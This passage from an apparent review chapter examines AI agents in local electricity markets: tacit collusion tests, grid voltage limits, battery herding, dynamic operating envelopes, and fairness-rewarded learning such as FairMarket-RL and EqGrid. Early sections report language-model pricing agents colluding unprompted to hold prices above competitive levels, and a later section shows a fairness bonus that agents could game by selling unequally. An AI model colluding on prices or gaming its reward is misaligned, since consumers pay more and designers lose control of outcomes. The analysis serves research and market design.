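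Sellers did not benefit from colluding in these sessions. At $96.26, a seller gains about $16 per lot, so a total profit of $378 implies roughly 23 trades out of a possible 150. The sellers held out for prices that buyers rarely accepted, and both sides missed gains from trade. When all sellers used GPT-4.1, the average price was $91.44, compared with $88.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more willing to compromise, though this difference could be due to chance.

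Sellers may be able to keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language-model sellers charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Their written plans suggest that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected competitors to retaliate. Small changes to the prompt had large effects on prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improved prompts made collusion more stable, and that the collusion carried over to markets with different demand. A software company that tunes its agents only for profit could unintentionally make their collusion more stable too.

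### How to tell tacit collusion from high prices

Tacit collusion depends on retaliation. Suppose two neighbours with large batteries each post a price every evening, and the street buys 10 kWh from the cheaper one. With a feed-in tariff of 10 ct and a retail tariff of 20 ct, both ask 18 ct, share the sales and gain 40 ct each. If one asks 17.9 ct instead, that neighbour sells all 10 kWh and gains 79 ct. If the other then asks 10 ct the next evening, neither gains anything. The first neighbour makes 79 ct over the two evenings instead of 80, so undercutting doesn't pay if the other seller retaliates for even one evening and the first values the next evening's gain as much as tonight's.

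Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, developed three tests for this behaviour:

- **Punishment of deviation.** They force one agent to make the bids that maximise its immediate profit. If the agents are colluding, the others should lower their bids for a while, reduce the deviator's profit, and later return to their old bids.
- **Dependence on memory and foresight.** They retrain the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Such agents can't punish yesterday's undercutting and have no reason to, so prices should fall.
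- **Unused profitable deviations.** They check whether an agent could raise its profit at once by changing its bid, and then let all agents respond to one another in turn. If the agents are colluding, profits should rise at first and then fall below their original level, as they do for the neighbour who undercuts.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated a market with four large generators on a grid with seven connection points. Demand didn't respond to price. They created 18 versions of the market by varying demand, the differences in generators' costs, and whether the cables had limits. Each agent used a neural network to learn over 100,000 rounds. It received its own output and profit and the prices across the grid, but not the other agents' bids.

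Cable limits mattered most, raising prices from only modestly above the competitive level to much higher. The four generators can produce 157 MW and demand peaks at 96 MW, so any three could supply everyone if the cables had no limits. When cables are full, the customers behind them may depend on one generator, which can charge high prices without cooperating with the others.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied the tests to three versions that looked suspicious and had stable prices. All three had cable limits.

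| Version | Punishment | With little memory or foresight | Unused profitable deviations | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Punishment disappears | Yes | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, by two of three competitors | Punishment disappears | Yes | Consistent with tacit collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | Little change | No | Market power caused by the grid |

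The second test gives weaker support than the table suggests. The original prediction was that prices would fall when agents lost their memory and foresight, but the agents' bids stayed about as high on the whole and only the punishment disappeared. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the grid kept prices high in all three versions, and that the agents had also learned to retaliate in two of them. Because the researchers chose the most suspicious cases, their results show that tacit collusion can arise but not how often it does.

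### From four generators to a street

Tacit collusion among many small households is less likely. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language-model sellers raised prices above the single-round equilibrium by 22% with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. When the language models competed with agents that used a simple form of reinforcement learning, prices stayed near the competitive level. A street where households buy their software from different companies would be protected by both the number of sellers and the variety of their methods.

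The price band also limits the harm from collusion. Generators in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market could bid up to €4,000 per MWh, and customers had to buy. In a local market, a buyer can always buy from the supplier instead. Colluding neighbours could take all the buyers' gains from the local market, but they couldn't raise a buyer's energy bill above what it would be without that market, unless the market also charges a membership fee.

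A market with a few aggregators would be closer to the case of the four generators. If three firms each bid on behalf of a third of a neighbourhood's batteries, the market has three sellers however many homes take part. Each firm can notice a competitor's price cut more easily than it could among hundreds of households. Even in a market with many sellers, a cable at capacity could leave the homes behind it dependent on one or two batteries.

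Collusion is harder in a real market because learning takes time and the weather affects prices. With one auction every 15 minutes, 100,000 rounds take almost three years, although a company could train its agents in a simulation first. Demand and costs were fixed within each version of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's market, so the price could fall only if a participant changed its bids. In a real neighbourhood, changes in cloud cover also affect the price, so an agent that punished every price drop would often start a price war when only the weather had changed.

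## Simulations of the grid: batteries, peaks and network limits

The simulations so far show who gains from a trade but mostly leave out whether the local grid can carry the electricity. Agents that compete well on price can still overload the grid.

### Why a feeder has limits

A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a transformer to the homes along it. Current heats the wires in proportion to its square, so doubling the load produces about four times the heat. The voltage at every home must also stay within a set range, with an upper limit of 253 V in much of Europe. Power flowing to the homes lowers the voltage along the line, while solar power flowing back towards the transformer raises it.

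Grid models calculate the voltage one stretch of line at a time. *Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* uses a common approximation. If P watts flow towards the transformer through a stretch with a resistance of r ohms, then, leaving out a term for reactive power (power that moves back and forth without doing useful work),

(voltage at the far end)² = (voltage at the near end)² + 2 × r × P

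Suppose three homes are connected along a line, with 0.1 ohms between the transformer and the first home and between each home and the next. The transformer supplies 240 V. At noon, each home has 10 kW of solar power to spare, and buyers on the next street offer 15 ct/kWh. Because the grid buys power at 10 ct/kWh and sells it at 20 ct/kWh, every one of these trades benefits both sides. But the first stretch of line then carries 30 kW, the second 20 kW and the third 10 kW, and the voltage rises to 252 V at the first home, 260 V at the second and 264 V at the third.

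The voltage at the last home stays within the limit only if

P₁ + 2 × P₂ + 3 × P₃ ≤ 32 kW

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the three homes' exports. Power from the last home passes through all three stretches, so each kW uses three times as much of the line's capacity as a kW from the first home. Nothing in the homes' bids reflects this.

### Fifty batteries in the cheapest hour

Batteries can overload a line even on a street without solar panels. Suppose a street has an evening peak of 100 kW and a load of 40 kW in the cheapest hour of the night. Fifty homes have batteries, and every agent charges at 3 kW in that hour. The load becomes 40 + 50 × 3 = 190 kW, almost twice the evening peak, and the wires produce 3.6 times as much heat as they do at that peak. If all fifty batteries also discharge together in the most expensive hour, the street goes from drawing 100 kW to exporting 50 kW.

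*Strategic Data Center Load Shifting* (2025) defines consumer and system objectives as misaligned when a shift in demand lowers the consumer's cost but raises the system's. The objectives of all fifty agents are misaligned with the system's in this sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes this kind of herding among the ways interacting agents could disrupt a smart grid.

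If the agents spread the same 150 kWh of charging over five hours in which other load is 40 kW, the total would be only 70 kW. But no household has a reason to choose another hour if the price in the cheapest hour doesn't rise as more batteries charge.

*Agent-Based Micro-Storage Management for the Smart Grid* (Vytelingum, Voice and colleagues, 2010) models home battery storage as a game. Each home's agent chooses when to charge and discharge its battery, and prices rise with total demand. In the Nash equilibrium, the batteries even out demand until no owner could save more by changing only their own schedule.

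Agents that always switch to the best response to yesterday's prices may never reach that equilibrium. If two hours are equally quiet, all fifty would charge in the first, find it expensive, move to the second, and then move back. Vytelingum and colleagues instead have their agents adapt gradually. If each agent moves a tenth of its charging per day towards the cheaper hour, the load ends up close to 115 kW in both. In their simulation of the British market, a 4 kWh battery saved its owner up to 13% on average. They also found an equilibrium in which 38% of households own a battery, since each additional battery reduces the price differences that make the others profitable.

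A follow-up, *Decentralised Control of Micro-Storage in the Smart Grid*, had the supplier adapt instead. It proved that when the supplier keeps adjusting prices in response to demand, its interaction with selfish battery agents is stable and settles at an efficient equilibrium. Consumers with an average of 10 kWh of storage saved up to 16% of their energy costs.

### Trading alone leaves the peak unchanged

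Local markets do not automatically have this effect. *Increasing the efficiency of local energy markets through residential demand response* (Mengelkamp, Bose and colleagues, 2018) simulated 100 German households that traded every 15 minutes for a year. Trading alone left the street's annual peak load unchanged, because it changed who paid whom but not when people used electricity. When households could also shift some of their demand to other times, the peak fell by up to 40%.

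That reduction came from a rule that ignores prices. Mengelkamp and colleagues had first tried having households move demand to cheaper periods, but this produced sudden spikes. Under the new rule, each household forecasts its load for the next 24 hours, takes whatever exceeds 70% of its own highest load, and moves it to the time when it uses least. It repeats this up to 96 times. The simulation assumes perfect forecasts and no energy losses, and most households would probably find it inconvenient to shift that much.

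### ALEX: a price that follows local supply and demand

The Autonomous Local Energy eXchange (ALEX), developed at the University of Alberta, again uses self-interested agents. Each agent has data only on its own building and trades, and is rewarded only for lowering the building's bill, not for helping the grid.

May (2024), in *Automated Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources using Local Energy Markets*, describes how the developers chose the pricing rule. They had two buyers and two sellers learn to trade under three rules, with supply ten times demand, equal to demand, and a tenth of it:

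- **The midpoint of each matched bid and ask.** Prices followed supply and demand, but when the two were equal, the agents' bids and asks drifted to the extremes of the price range.
- **Trades only when bid and ask are identical.** Prices never settled, probably because the agents traded too rarely to learn much.
- **Each buyer pays its own bid and each seller receives its own ask.** Bids and asks stayed close together and followed supply and demand. The organiser keeps the difference.

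The developers chose the third rule and called it truthful, though it isn't in the usual sense, because bidders who pay their own bid have a reason to bid low. The experiment shows only that such agents learn to quote close to the going price.

From the learned prices they fitted a formula, in Canadian cents per kWh:

buyer's price = 14.26 − 2.54 × (local supply / local demand)

seller's price = 12.99 − 2.80 × (local supply / local demand)

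Both prices stay between what the grid pays for electricity and what it charges. If neighbours offer 60 kWh at noon and want 30 kWh, the ratio of supply to demand is 2 and buyers pay 9.2 ct per kWh. If batteries buy another 30 kWh, the ratio falls to 1 and the price rises to 11.7 ct, so the next battery does better to charge in another hour. In the evening, each battery that discharges lowers the price for the others. This prevents herding because the price gets worse as more agents make the same choice.

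*Transactive Local Energy Markets Enable Community-Level Resource Coordination Using Individual Rewards* (May and Musilek, 2024) tested ALEX on a year of hourly data from 17 buildings with solar panels and batteries. A program found the best battery schedule for each building in turn, holding the others' schedules fixed, and cycled through the buildings until the schedules hardly changed. The resulting schedules approximate a Nash equilibrium.

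They compared this with a community that leaves its batteries unused and with one where each building uses its battery to smooth its own load without trading. Later, May trained reinforcement-learning agents on the same data. The load factor in the table is the average load divided by the peak, so a higher value means a flatter load. Ramping is how much the community's load changes from one hour to the next.

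| Measure | Batteries unused | Each building smooths its own load | ALEX, perfect forecasts | ALEX, learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily peak | 25.6 kW | 20.0 kW | 19.4 kW | 18.7 kW |
| Highest load of the year | 49.1 kW | 42.4 kW | 42.4 kW | 41.2 kW |
| Ramping | 4.28 kW | 2.87 kW | 2.84 kW | 3.15 kW |
| Daily load factor | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Average daily exports | 77.5 kWh | 26.5 kWh | 12.5 kWh | 12.0 kWh |

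Most of the reduction in the peak came from the batteries rather than the market. The average daily peak fell by 22% when each building smoothed its own load and by 24% under ALEX with perfect forecasts, and the highest load of the year was the same in both cases. The market had a larger effect on exports, halving them because buildings with room in their batteries bought their neighbours' surplus. The ALEX agents only tried to lower their bills, but they matched or beat buildings programmed to reduce their peaks. Storing more energy also wasted more, which raised the community's net use from 181 to 190 kWh a day.

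The learning agents had no forecasts, and their ramping was worse than that of buildings that smoothed their own load with perfect forecasts. The agents also trained 117 times on the same year of data that the table reports, so new weather would be a harder test. During training, the average daily peak fell almost in step with bills (a correlation of −0.98), but the highest load of the year followed bills only loosely (about −0.47). This is a weakness for grid operators, who have to build for the hour of highest load.

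ALEX's price would fail to prevent overloads in several situations:

- When neighbours have nothing to sell, the ratio is zero however much they want to buy. If the supplier offers a cheap hour at 2 am, nothing in the local price stops the fifty batteries from charging together.
- When supply is more than about three times demand, both prices are at their lower limit, and further surplus no longer changes them.
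- The price is the same for the whole community. If supply and demand balance, it doesn't show that all the sellers are at the end of one line and all the buyers are on another. May and Musilek's simulation has no cables, so it can't detect this.
- An owner with a large battery can move the ratio by holding back power. In these simulations, the formula sets the agents' bids and asks, and the agents choose only when to use their batteries. May acknowledges that agents that learn prices, quantities and battery use together remain undemonstrated.

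### Charging each trade for its effect on the network

One remedy is to add the missing information to the price. Ordinary network charges do this badly because they are the same for every trade. Mengelkamp and colleagues calculated that, under the German rules of the time, a seller with solar panels on the public grid would have had to ask 36.7 ct/kWh to cover all fees and taxes, while the supplier charged 29.9 ct. These fees would have ruled out every trade, including those that relieve the grid.

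A charge can instead depend on where the power enters the line. In the three-home example it would work as follows:

1. The grid operator calculates how much a kWh from each home adds to the voltage at the tightest point. The three homes' effects are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3.
2. It announces a price per unit of effect, such as 3 ct. The homes then pay 3, 6 and 9 ct per kWh.
3. The agents decide how much to export. At 15 ct/kWh, all three still profit and export everything, so the voltage would be too high.
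4. The operator raises the price until the exports fit. At 5 ct, the homes pay 5, 10 and 15 ct. The first two still export 10 kWh each in the hour, and the third only breaks even, so the operator accepts only the 0.7 kWh that fits.

In this way, a common shadow price leads agents to one efficient outcome among the many generalised Nash equilibria of a shared line. It also rewards homes for relieving the line, so the third home could earn 15 ct for each kWh its battery absorbs at noon. Pan and colleagues' flexibility market had no such charge for loading a cable.

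Large grids in some countries already have prices that differ by location. *Learning a local trading strategy* (2024) notes that batteries which minimise their costs under such prices should use more renewable power and relieve local bottlenecks. To set such prices on a residential street, the operator would need measurements and a network model for each line. May objects that a stable grid depends on many things at once, and that calculating prices for all of them takes a lot of computation and again requires a central controller.

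The charges are also unequal. From one hour of exports, the first home keeps 100 ct, the second 50 ct and the third nothing, while the operator collects 160 ct. The third home is charged for its position on the line, which it probably didn't choose with solar exports in mind. The operator can return the money, but it needs a rule for doing so.

### Limits that change through the day

A charge works only if agents respond as the operator expects. A dynamic operating envelope instead directly limits how much each connection may export or import in each period. Agents can trade freely within these limits. *Economic Fairness of Operating Envelopes for Distributed Energy Resource Aggregations* (Rhodes and Mathieu, 2026) reports that Australia uses such envelopes to manage rooftop solar power.

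*Fair Dynamic Operating Envelopes using Distributed Multi-Period Optimal Power Flow* sets the limits in stages:

1. The operator feeds line data and expected demand, solar and wind output into a network model.
2. A program finds the largest total export in each hour that keeps every voltage and flow within its limits. In the three-home example, the homes may export 10, 10 and 0.7 kW.
3. The operator releases all or part of this total, keeping the rest as a margin.
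4. A second program shares out the released amount. It makes the largest percentage of solar or wind power that any one home loses over the day as small as possible, without letting the total loss rise beyond a set budget. No limit may rise above the one from step 2, so the last home in the example still gets at most 0.7 kW at noon. The program can only make up for this by cutting that home's limits less than the others' in other hours.
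5. Batteries adjust to the limits, and a more exact model checks the resulting voltages.

On a standard test network over 24 hours, no home lost more than 11.3% of its output, and Jain's fairness index was close to 1. However, the total energy lost, which the index doesn't measure, nearly tripled from 2.09 to 5.77 MWh. In the more exact model, no lines were overloaded and all voltages stayed within the range.

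### Who bears the limits

Homes at the end of a line usually lose the most when operators curtail (cut back) solar power. Rhodes and Mathieu compared four ways of setting limits on a test network with 56 connection points, which they altered so that it couldn't carry all the power offered.

| How the limits are set | Share of generating capacity that can export |
|---|---|
| Largest total export | 60% |
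| Proportional fairness (largest sum of the logarithms of the limits) | 42% |
| Equal limits, then any unused capacity shared out | 33% |
| Equal limits | 31% |

Setting limits to maximize total export left most connections away from the substation with a limit of zero. Giving every connection the same limit roughly halved the total. Part of this loss probably comes from the test network, where six large commercial sites near the substation have about ten times the capacity of the others. A limit that suits a house leaves most of a warehouse's solar capacity unused.

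Rhodes and Mathieu propose that an aggregator use the limits with the largest total export and then share the income more fairly. In the three-home example, equal limits of 5.3 kW would earn each home 80 ct in the hour, or 240 ct in total, while the limits with the largest total export earn 310 ct. The aggregator pays each home the 80 ct it would have earned under equal limits and divides the remaining 70 ct in proportion to exports. The homes receive 114, 114 and 82 ct, so all three earn more than with equal limits.

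The method needs an aggregator that controls the devices and whose members agree to pool their income. When the limits apply to consumption, a household at the end of the line may also be unable to run its air conditioning for a while. Rhodes and Mathieu count this as a real drawback of unequal limits, and money cannot fix it.

Even equal treatment has several meanings. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (Matt, Shilov and Bolognani, 2026) shows that existing curtailment schemes are versions of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of a reference amount, and that they differ in the reference they use. Suppose the three homes each have 15 kW to spare. If the reference is that surplus, each may export 5.3 kW. If it is what each home could export with the line to itself, the last home's reference is only 10.7 kW, and the limits become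 6.2, 6.2 and 4.4 kW. Both versions give every home an equal fraction, but under the second a home can get less because of its poor location.

*Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge* (2026) uses the size of each home's grid connection as the reference. As its fairness setting became stricter, the smallest limit rose and the differences between customers shrank. This reference favours households that paid for a larger connection.

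*Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity and the Impacts of Strategic Solar PV Curtailment* (2025) found that sharing capacity fairly raised net profits, and that curtailing about 5% of solar output let the simulated network take about 50% more solar power. Small losses for existing owners can therefore make room for neighbours who also want panels.

Fair treatment may also keep people in a scheme. *Fairness as an Investment* (2026) models a virtual power plant, a pool of small devices that an aggregator runs as if they were one power station, in which participants lose interest when the aggregator rarely calls on them. Moderate fairness raised long-run profit, but calling on all participants almost equally could reduce it, because the aggregator then relied less on the most efficient ones. When fair treatment had only a weak effect on participants' engagement, even the more flexible version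 of the fairness rule lost money when set to require a high degree of fairness.

### What the simulations leave out

Many of these results depend on good forecasts. Mengelkamp and colleagues and the first ALEX simulation assume perfect forecasts, and *Fairness-aware Dynamic Hosting Capacity* leaves uncertain demand to future work. A small error can push the voltage over the limit. If the transformer in the three-home example supplies 242 V instead of the expected 240 V, exports that would have just fit the limit raise the last home to 254.9 V. Solar inverters, which connect panels to the grid, usually switch off when the voltage gets too high, so the last home could lose all its solar output.

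Devices and communication links also fail. May leaves hardware, communications and cybersecurity to the system's commercial development. If the link to the market breaks and each battery falls back on a factory setting, such as charging at 1 am, the fifty batteries could all charge at once again. Shared software could cause a similar problem. ALEX's learning agents all used copies of one neural network, trained on the pooled experience of all 17 buildings, so a mistake in it could appear in every building at once.

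The agents in these simulations always carry out their plans, but residents may override those plans. If twenty people come home and charge their cars at 7 kW straight away, they add 140 kW to the street's 100 kW evening peak, whatever schedule their agents had chosen.

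## Simulations that build fairness into rewards and price limits

In most of the simulations so far, agents followed their owners' interests and the designer influenced them only through prices, charges and limits. FairMarket-RL changes what the agents pursue by giving them extra points during training for fair outcomes, so that they learn to leave some of the gain to their neighbours. In EqGrid, a newer simulation, the agents stay selfish while another program sets the highest and lowest prices at which they may trade and decides who receives a subsidy.

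### How FairMarket-RL rewards fair trading

Jadhav and colleagues built FairMarket-RL around an hourly double auction. Each hour has the same steps:

1. Every household receives a forecast of its own consumption and solar output.
2. Prosumers with a surplus offer a quantity at a price from a menu that runs from 10 to 30 ct/kWh.
3. Consumers bid for the quantity they need, always at the supplier's retail price. Prosumers who are short of power can bid too.
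4. The double auction clears, and the supplier covers the rest.
5. A language model reads a summary of the trades and returns three scores between 0 and 1.

The grid score is 1 when neighbours meet all of the demand and 0 when the supplier meets all of it. The seller-equality score is 1 when all sellers sell the same amount. The price score is 1 when prices lie close to their median. A prosumer's reward for the hour is then

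reward = profit + λ₁ × β₁ × (grid score) + λ₂ × β₂ × (price score) + λ₃ × β₃ × (seller-equality score) × (own sales / all sellers' sales)

The β values set how much each score is worth compared with money. The λ weights rise from 0 to 1 during training, so that agents learn to trade profitably before fairness starts to count. Training lasts 10,000 episodes. The weights on the grid and price scores rise between episodes 200 and 3,000, and the weight on seller equality rises between episodes 3,000 and 8,000.

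Jadhav and colleagues tested the agents in three communities:

| | Pilot | Larger community | Community with real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosumers | 3 | 10 | 10, of whom 3 have batteries |
| Consumers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Period | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Grid score | 0.80 to 0.85 | about 0.72 | just under 0.8 |
| Seller-equality score | about 0.90 | about 0.90 | above 0.8 |
| Price score | above 0.95 | above 0.95 | near its target |
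| Consumers' bills, compared with buying only from the supplier | not reported | 27 to 28% lower | about 30% lower |

Neighbours traded about 54% of the energy among themselves in all three communities. The learning probably did not produce this figure, because Jadhav and colleagues describe the split between local and grid trade as calibrated and list a target balance between the two among the training goals.

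In the real-data community, prosumers with batteries earned about $240 each over the 90 days, and those with only solar panels earned about $160. When solar output fell by 20%, consumers' spending rose by 7% and sellers' profits fell by 10%, but sales remained spread among many sellers.

Jadhav, Sevak, Das and their co-authors published the journal version in *Utilities Policy* in 2026, using the same three scores. In it, "scalable" means that the reward and the type of agent can move from a small community to a larger one without being redesigned.

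### Did the fairness bonus cause the fairness?

The only baseline for the bill savings is buying all power from the supplier. This baseline is weak because consumers who get about half their power from neighbours at less than the retail price save money whether or not the agents are rewarded for fairness. Comparing against the same market without the three bonuses would isolate their effect.

The seller-equality score was high throughout training in the pilot, and it rose substantially during the first 1,000 episodes in the real-data community. By the stated schedule, the bonus for seller equality has no weight until episode 3,000, so it can't have caused either result.

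Some of the money amounts are also implausible. The larger community's three consumers paid average monthly bills of $295, $310 and $325, a total of about $2,790 over 90 days. The community traded 4,220 kWh in that time. Even if the three consumers had bought all of it, they would have paid 66 ct/kWh, more than twice the highest price on the menu.

An earlier, smaller experiment did switch the bonuses off. In *FairMarket-RL*, the first paper on the system, Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025) trained two sellers and one buyer for 20,000 rounds. A language model scored how fair the market was to the buyer and how equal the sellers were. With the bonuses, the two scores averaged 0.88 and 0.87, and neither seller made more than 57% of the sales. Without them, the scores stayed at 0.35 to 0.40, the share of demand met fell to about 70%, and the seller with the larger stock earned about 35% more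 than the other.

This is the best evidence that the bonuses work, but the paper has inconsistencies of its own. One seller has 8 to 25 units in stock, the other has 10 to 30, and the buyer wants 20 to 50. If every value in these ranges is equally likely, the sellers can meet the full demand in only about 56% of rounds, yet Jadhav and colleagues report 92.1%. They also say that the sellers' profits became equal around round 4,500, when the weight on seller equality reached its maximum, but under their schedule that weight starts to rise at round 6,000.

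### A fairness bonus that can reward inequality

Another problem with the reward formula is that it multiplies the seller-equality score by the seller's own share of sales, so a seller can raise its bonus by selling more than the others, as long as the score falls slowly enough.

Jadhav and colleagues don't give a formula for the score and state only that it is 1 when sellers sell equal amounts. Suppose it behaves like Jain's index, the usual measure for this purpose. If one of two sellers makes a share s of the sales, its bonus, leaving out the weights, is

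s × J = s / (2 × (s² + (1 − s)²))

When two sellers have equal shares of sales, J is 1 and each seller's bonus is 0.50. If one seller makes 55% of the sales, J falls to 0.99 and that seller's bonus rises to 0.54. The bonus is largest at a share of 1/√2, or 71%, where it reaches 0.60 and the other seller gets 0.25. With n sellers, if all but one divide the remaining sales equally, that one seller's bonus is largest at a share of 1/√n. These figures follow from the reward formula and do not appear in the paper.

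| Number of sellers | Bonus at equal shares | Share of sales with the largest bonus | Largest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 71% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 58% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.21 |

With ten sellers, a prosumer that sells three times its equal share doubles its fairness bonus. The sellers' total bonus is largest when they all sell the same amount, but each agent learns from its own reward.

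The result depends on the shape of the score. Any measure that changes smoothly and peaks at equal shares is almost flat near the peak, so a small inequality barely lowers the score, and a seller gains more from the extra sales than it loses from the lower score. A score that drops sharply would prevent this. If it were 1 minus the difference between the two sellers' shares, a 55% share would give a score of 0.90 and a bonus of 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 at equal shares. The paper doesn't show which of these the language model's scores resemble. The simplest fix is to pay every seller the same bonus, J, without multiplying it by the seller's share.

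Equal incentives don't guarantee equal sales, but if both sellers try to make 71% of the sales, they may undercut each other and each end up near 50%, at a lower price for buyers. The bonus does the most damage when one seller has larger panels or a battery, because that seller can sell more and the bonus doesn't limit its sales.

None of the three scores measures how buyers and sellers share the gain. Suppose the feed-in tariff is 10 ct per kWh, the retail price is 20 ct, and all sellers ask 19.5 ct and sell equal amounts that together cover the whole demand. All three scores are then 1, but buyers gain 0.5 ct per kWh and sellers gain 9.5 ct. Consumers' agents can't push the price down because they always bid the retail price. The later design doesn't include the first paper's score for how the market treats buyers.

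### Why use a language model to keep score?

The trade records are enough to calculate the three scores exactly. The grid score is the share of demand that neighbours met, and the other two need only quantities and prices. Jadhav and colleagues use such formulas to evaluate the larger community, where Jain's index was above 0.90 in about two-thirds of the hours and never below 0.70.

The language model's scores also don't match their definitions well. On the pilot's representative day, the supplier covered most of the demand from midnight to 7 am and after 5 pm, 14 hours in all. If the grid score were the local share of demand, it would be at most 0.5 in those hours. Even with a perfect score in the other ten, the daily average could not exceed 0.71, but the model's scores settled at 0.80 to 0.85. Either the model scored too high or it used a scale that the paper doesn't describe.

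A formula also takes less computation than a language model and is more reliable. If a training episode covers 30 days, as the pilot did, scoring every hour of 10,000 episodes would take 7.2 million calls to the language model. In the first paper, Jadhav and colleagues discard every round in which the model returns an invalid answer, so if unusual outcomes cause more invalid answers, the agents learn less from the cases where guidance matters most.

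Jadhav and colleagues prefer a language model to fixed formulas because designers have to choose and tune formulas for each market, while a language model can weigh prices, profits, unsold stock and unmet demand together. This could help a community that can describe fairness only in words, such as "nobody on a low income should pay more than last year". But the test without the model also removed the fairness bonuses, so it shows only that rewarding fairness changed the outcome. A test with the same bonuses calculated by formula would show whether the language model adds anything. A community could also use a language model once to turn its description into a formula, which members could check before training starts.

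### Fairness as a limit

The designer of the FairMarket-RL reward has to guess how much a point of fairness is worth in money. If the guess is too low, the agents ignore fairness, and if it's too high, they neglect trade. With constrained learning, the designer instead sets a minimum level of fairness, and the training program finds the penalty that achieves it.

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, do this with Jain's index. After each round, the program calculates the index exactly and updates the penalty weight λ:

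new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (minimum − J)

The weight stays between zero and a cap. Suppose a local energy market sets the minimum index at 0.85. In the three-household example, a price of 18 ct gives an index of 0.51, so the weight keeps rising. At 15 ct the index is 0.89, so the weight falls.

Ekpo and colleagues tested the method on three simulated hospital workers who resuscitate a patient together. The aim was to divide the work evenly.

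| Training method | Tasks completed | Jain's index of workload |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 83% | 0.33 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 10 | 87% | 0.43 |
| Fixed penalty weight of 30 | 90% | 0.47 |
| Minimum index of 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 |
| Minimum index of 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Minimum index of 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 |
| Minimum index of 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 |

Without a fairness term, the index was 0.33, the lowest possible value with three agents, which means one worker did all the work. With the adaptive penalty, the agents shared the work much more evenly. However, with the required minimum set at 0.75, the average index was only 0.67. Ekpo and colleagues report that training satisfied the constraint 99% of the time, so their measure of satisfaction must differ from the index at the end of a round. A designer who adopts this method should therefore check the final split of the gains.

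The hospital agents also differ from trading agents in that they all receive the same reward, so none of them gives up anything by helping another.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) applies constrained learning to buildings with batteries. Each building's agent lowers its own energy cost, and a penalty on the group's total consumption keeps the grid out of critical peaks. The agents communicate to reach a common value for this penalty, which works like the shared shadow price of a cable. A second, private penalty ensures that each building meets its own demand, but only on average over the long run, so a household could still go short on a particular evening.

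The cost of a fairness limit depends partly on how strictly the designer sets it. In the simulated virtual power plant of *Fairness as an Investment*, the Gini coefficient for how much the aggregator called on each participant was 0.36 to 0.38 when only profit counted and about 0.25 when the aggregator called on everyone almost equally. A flexible version of the fairness rule produced almost the same coefficient as the strict version and earned noticeably more profit.

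### One reward for the whole community

A programmer can also reward every agent for the community's result. Lou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Expert Workflow*, reward every agent for a low total cost across all prosumers and penalise voltages outside the limits. During training, language models write a model of each household's equipment and wishes, and the agents learn partly by imitating the resulting strategies. The trained agents had lower costs and fewer voltage violations than agents trained with the comparison methods.

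This reward contains no information about who gains. Payments between neighbours cancel out of the total cost, so an agent scores the same whether its household pays a high or a low local price. The split depends on a number κ that fixes the local price in advance:

local price = feed-in tariff + κ × (retail price − feed-in tariff)

With tariffs of 10 and 20 ct, κ = 0.5 gives a price of 15 ct. Learning increases the total gain, and the designer decides how to split it by choosing κ. Lou and colleagues assume that every household accepts this centrally set price and, in effect, that an owner will accept an agent that runs the household's battery for the benefit of the street.

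### EqGrid: selfish traders inside price limits

Jadhav and More (2026), in *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, do not use the language model in the traders' rewards. (Kunal Jadhav of Arizona State University is not the Jadhav who worked on FairMarket-RL.) Their simulation, EqGrid, models a residential community in Budapest on a winter day. Income, household size, insulation and heating type follow statistics from EU-SILC, the European Union's survey of income and living conditions.

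The market has three layers, each working at its own speed:

- **Every six hours**, a language model receives a summary of the community: the distribution of energy burdens, the share of poor households and the current tariffs. It returns a price ceiling, a price floor, a subsidy level for low-income households and a carbon allowance per household. Its instructions are to reduce inequality without raising the community's net cost.
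- **Every hour**, trading agents bid in a double auction and run their households' batteries. They learn by reinforcement to raise their own rewards, which include the subsidy.
- **Before any trade takes effect**, a program calculates the voltages and power flows. If a limit would be broken, it reduces all households' trades by the same factor until everything fits.

The agents don't need retraining when the price limits change, because each agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and the market program converts it into a price within those limits. With a floor of 12 ct and a ceiling of 16 ct, a choice of 0.7 becomes a bid of 14.8 ct.

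A household's energy burden is the share of its income spent on energy, and Jadhav and More measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of these burdens. They compared the language model with a fixed rule that lowers the ceiling as inequality rises and sets the subsidy by how many households are behind on their bills. They averaged the results over five simulated populations.

| Policy | Gini coefficient of energy burden | Average energy burden | Cost per day |
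|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.351 | 24.7% | €148.0 |
| Fixed rule | 0.330 | 21.7% | €135.7 |
| Language model | 0.305 | 17.7% | €120.3 |

The language model clearly reduced inequality compared with no policy. Its advantage over the fixed rule was 0.025 (95% confidence interval −0.003 to 0.052) and was not significant in one of the two statistical tests, so Jadhav and More call this advantage only suggestive. The cost difference between the two policies was more robust.

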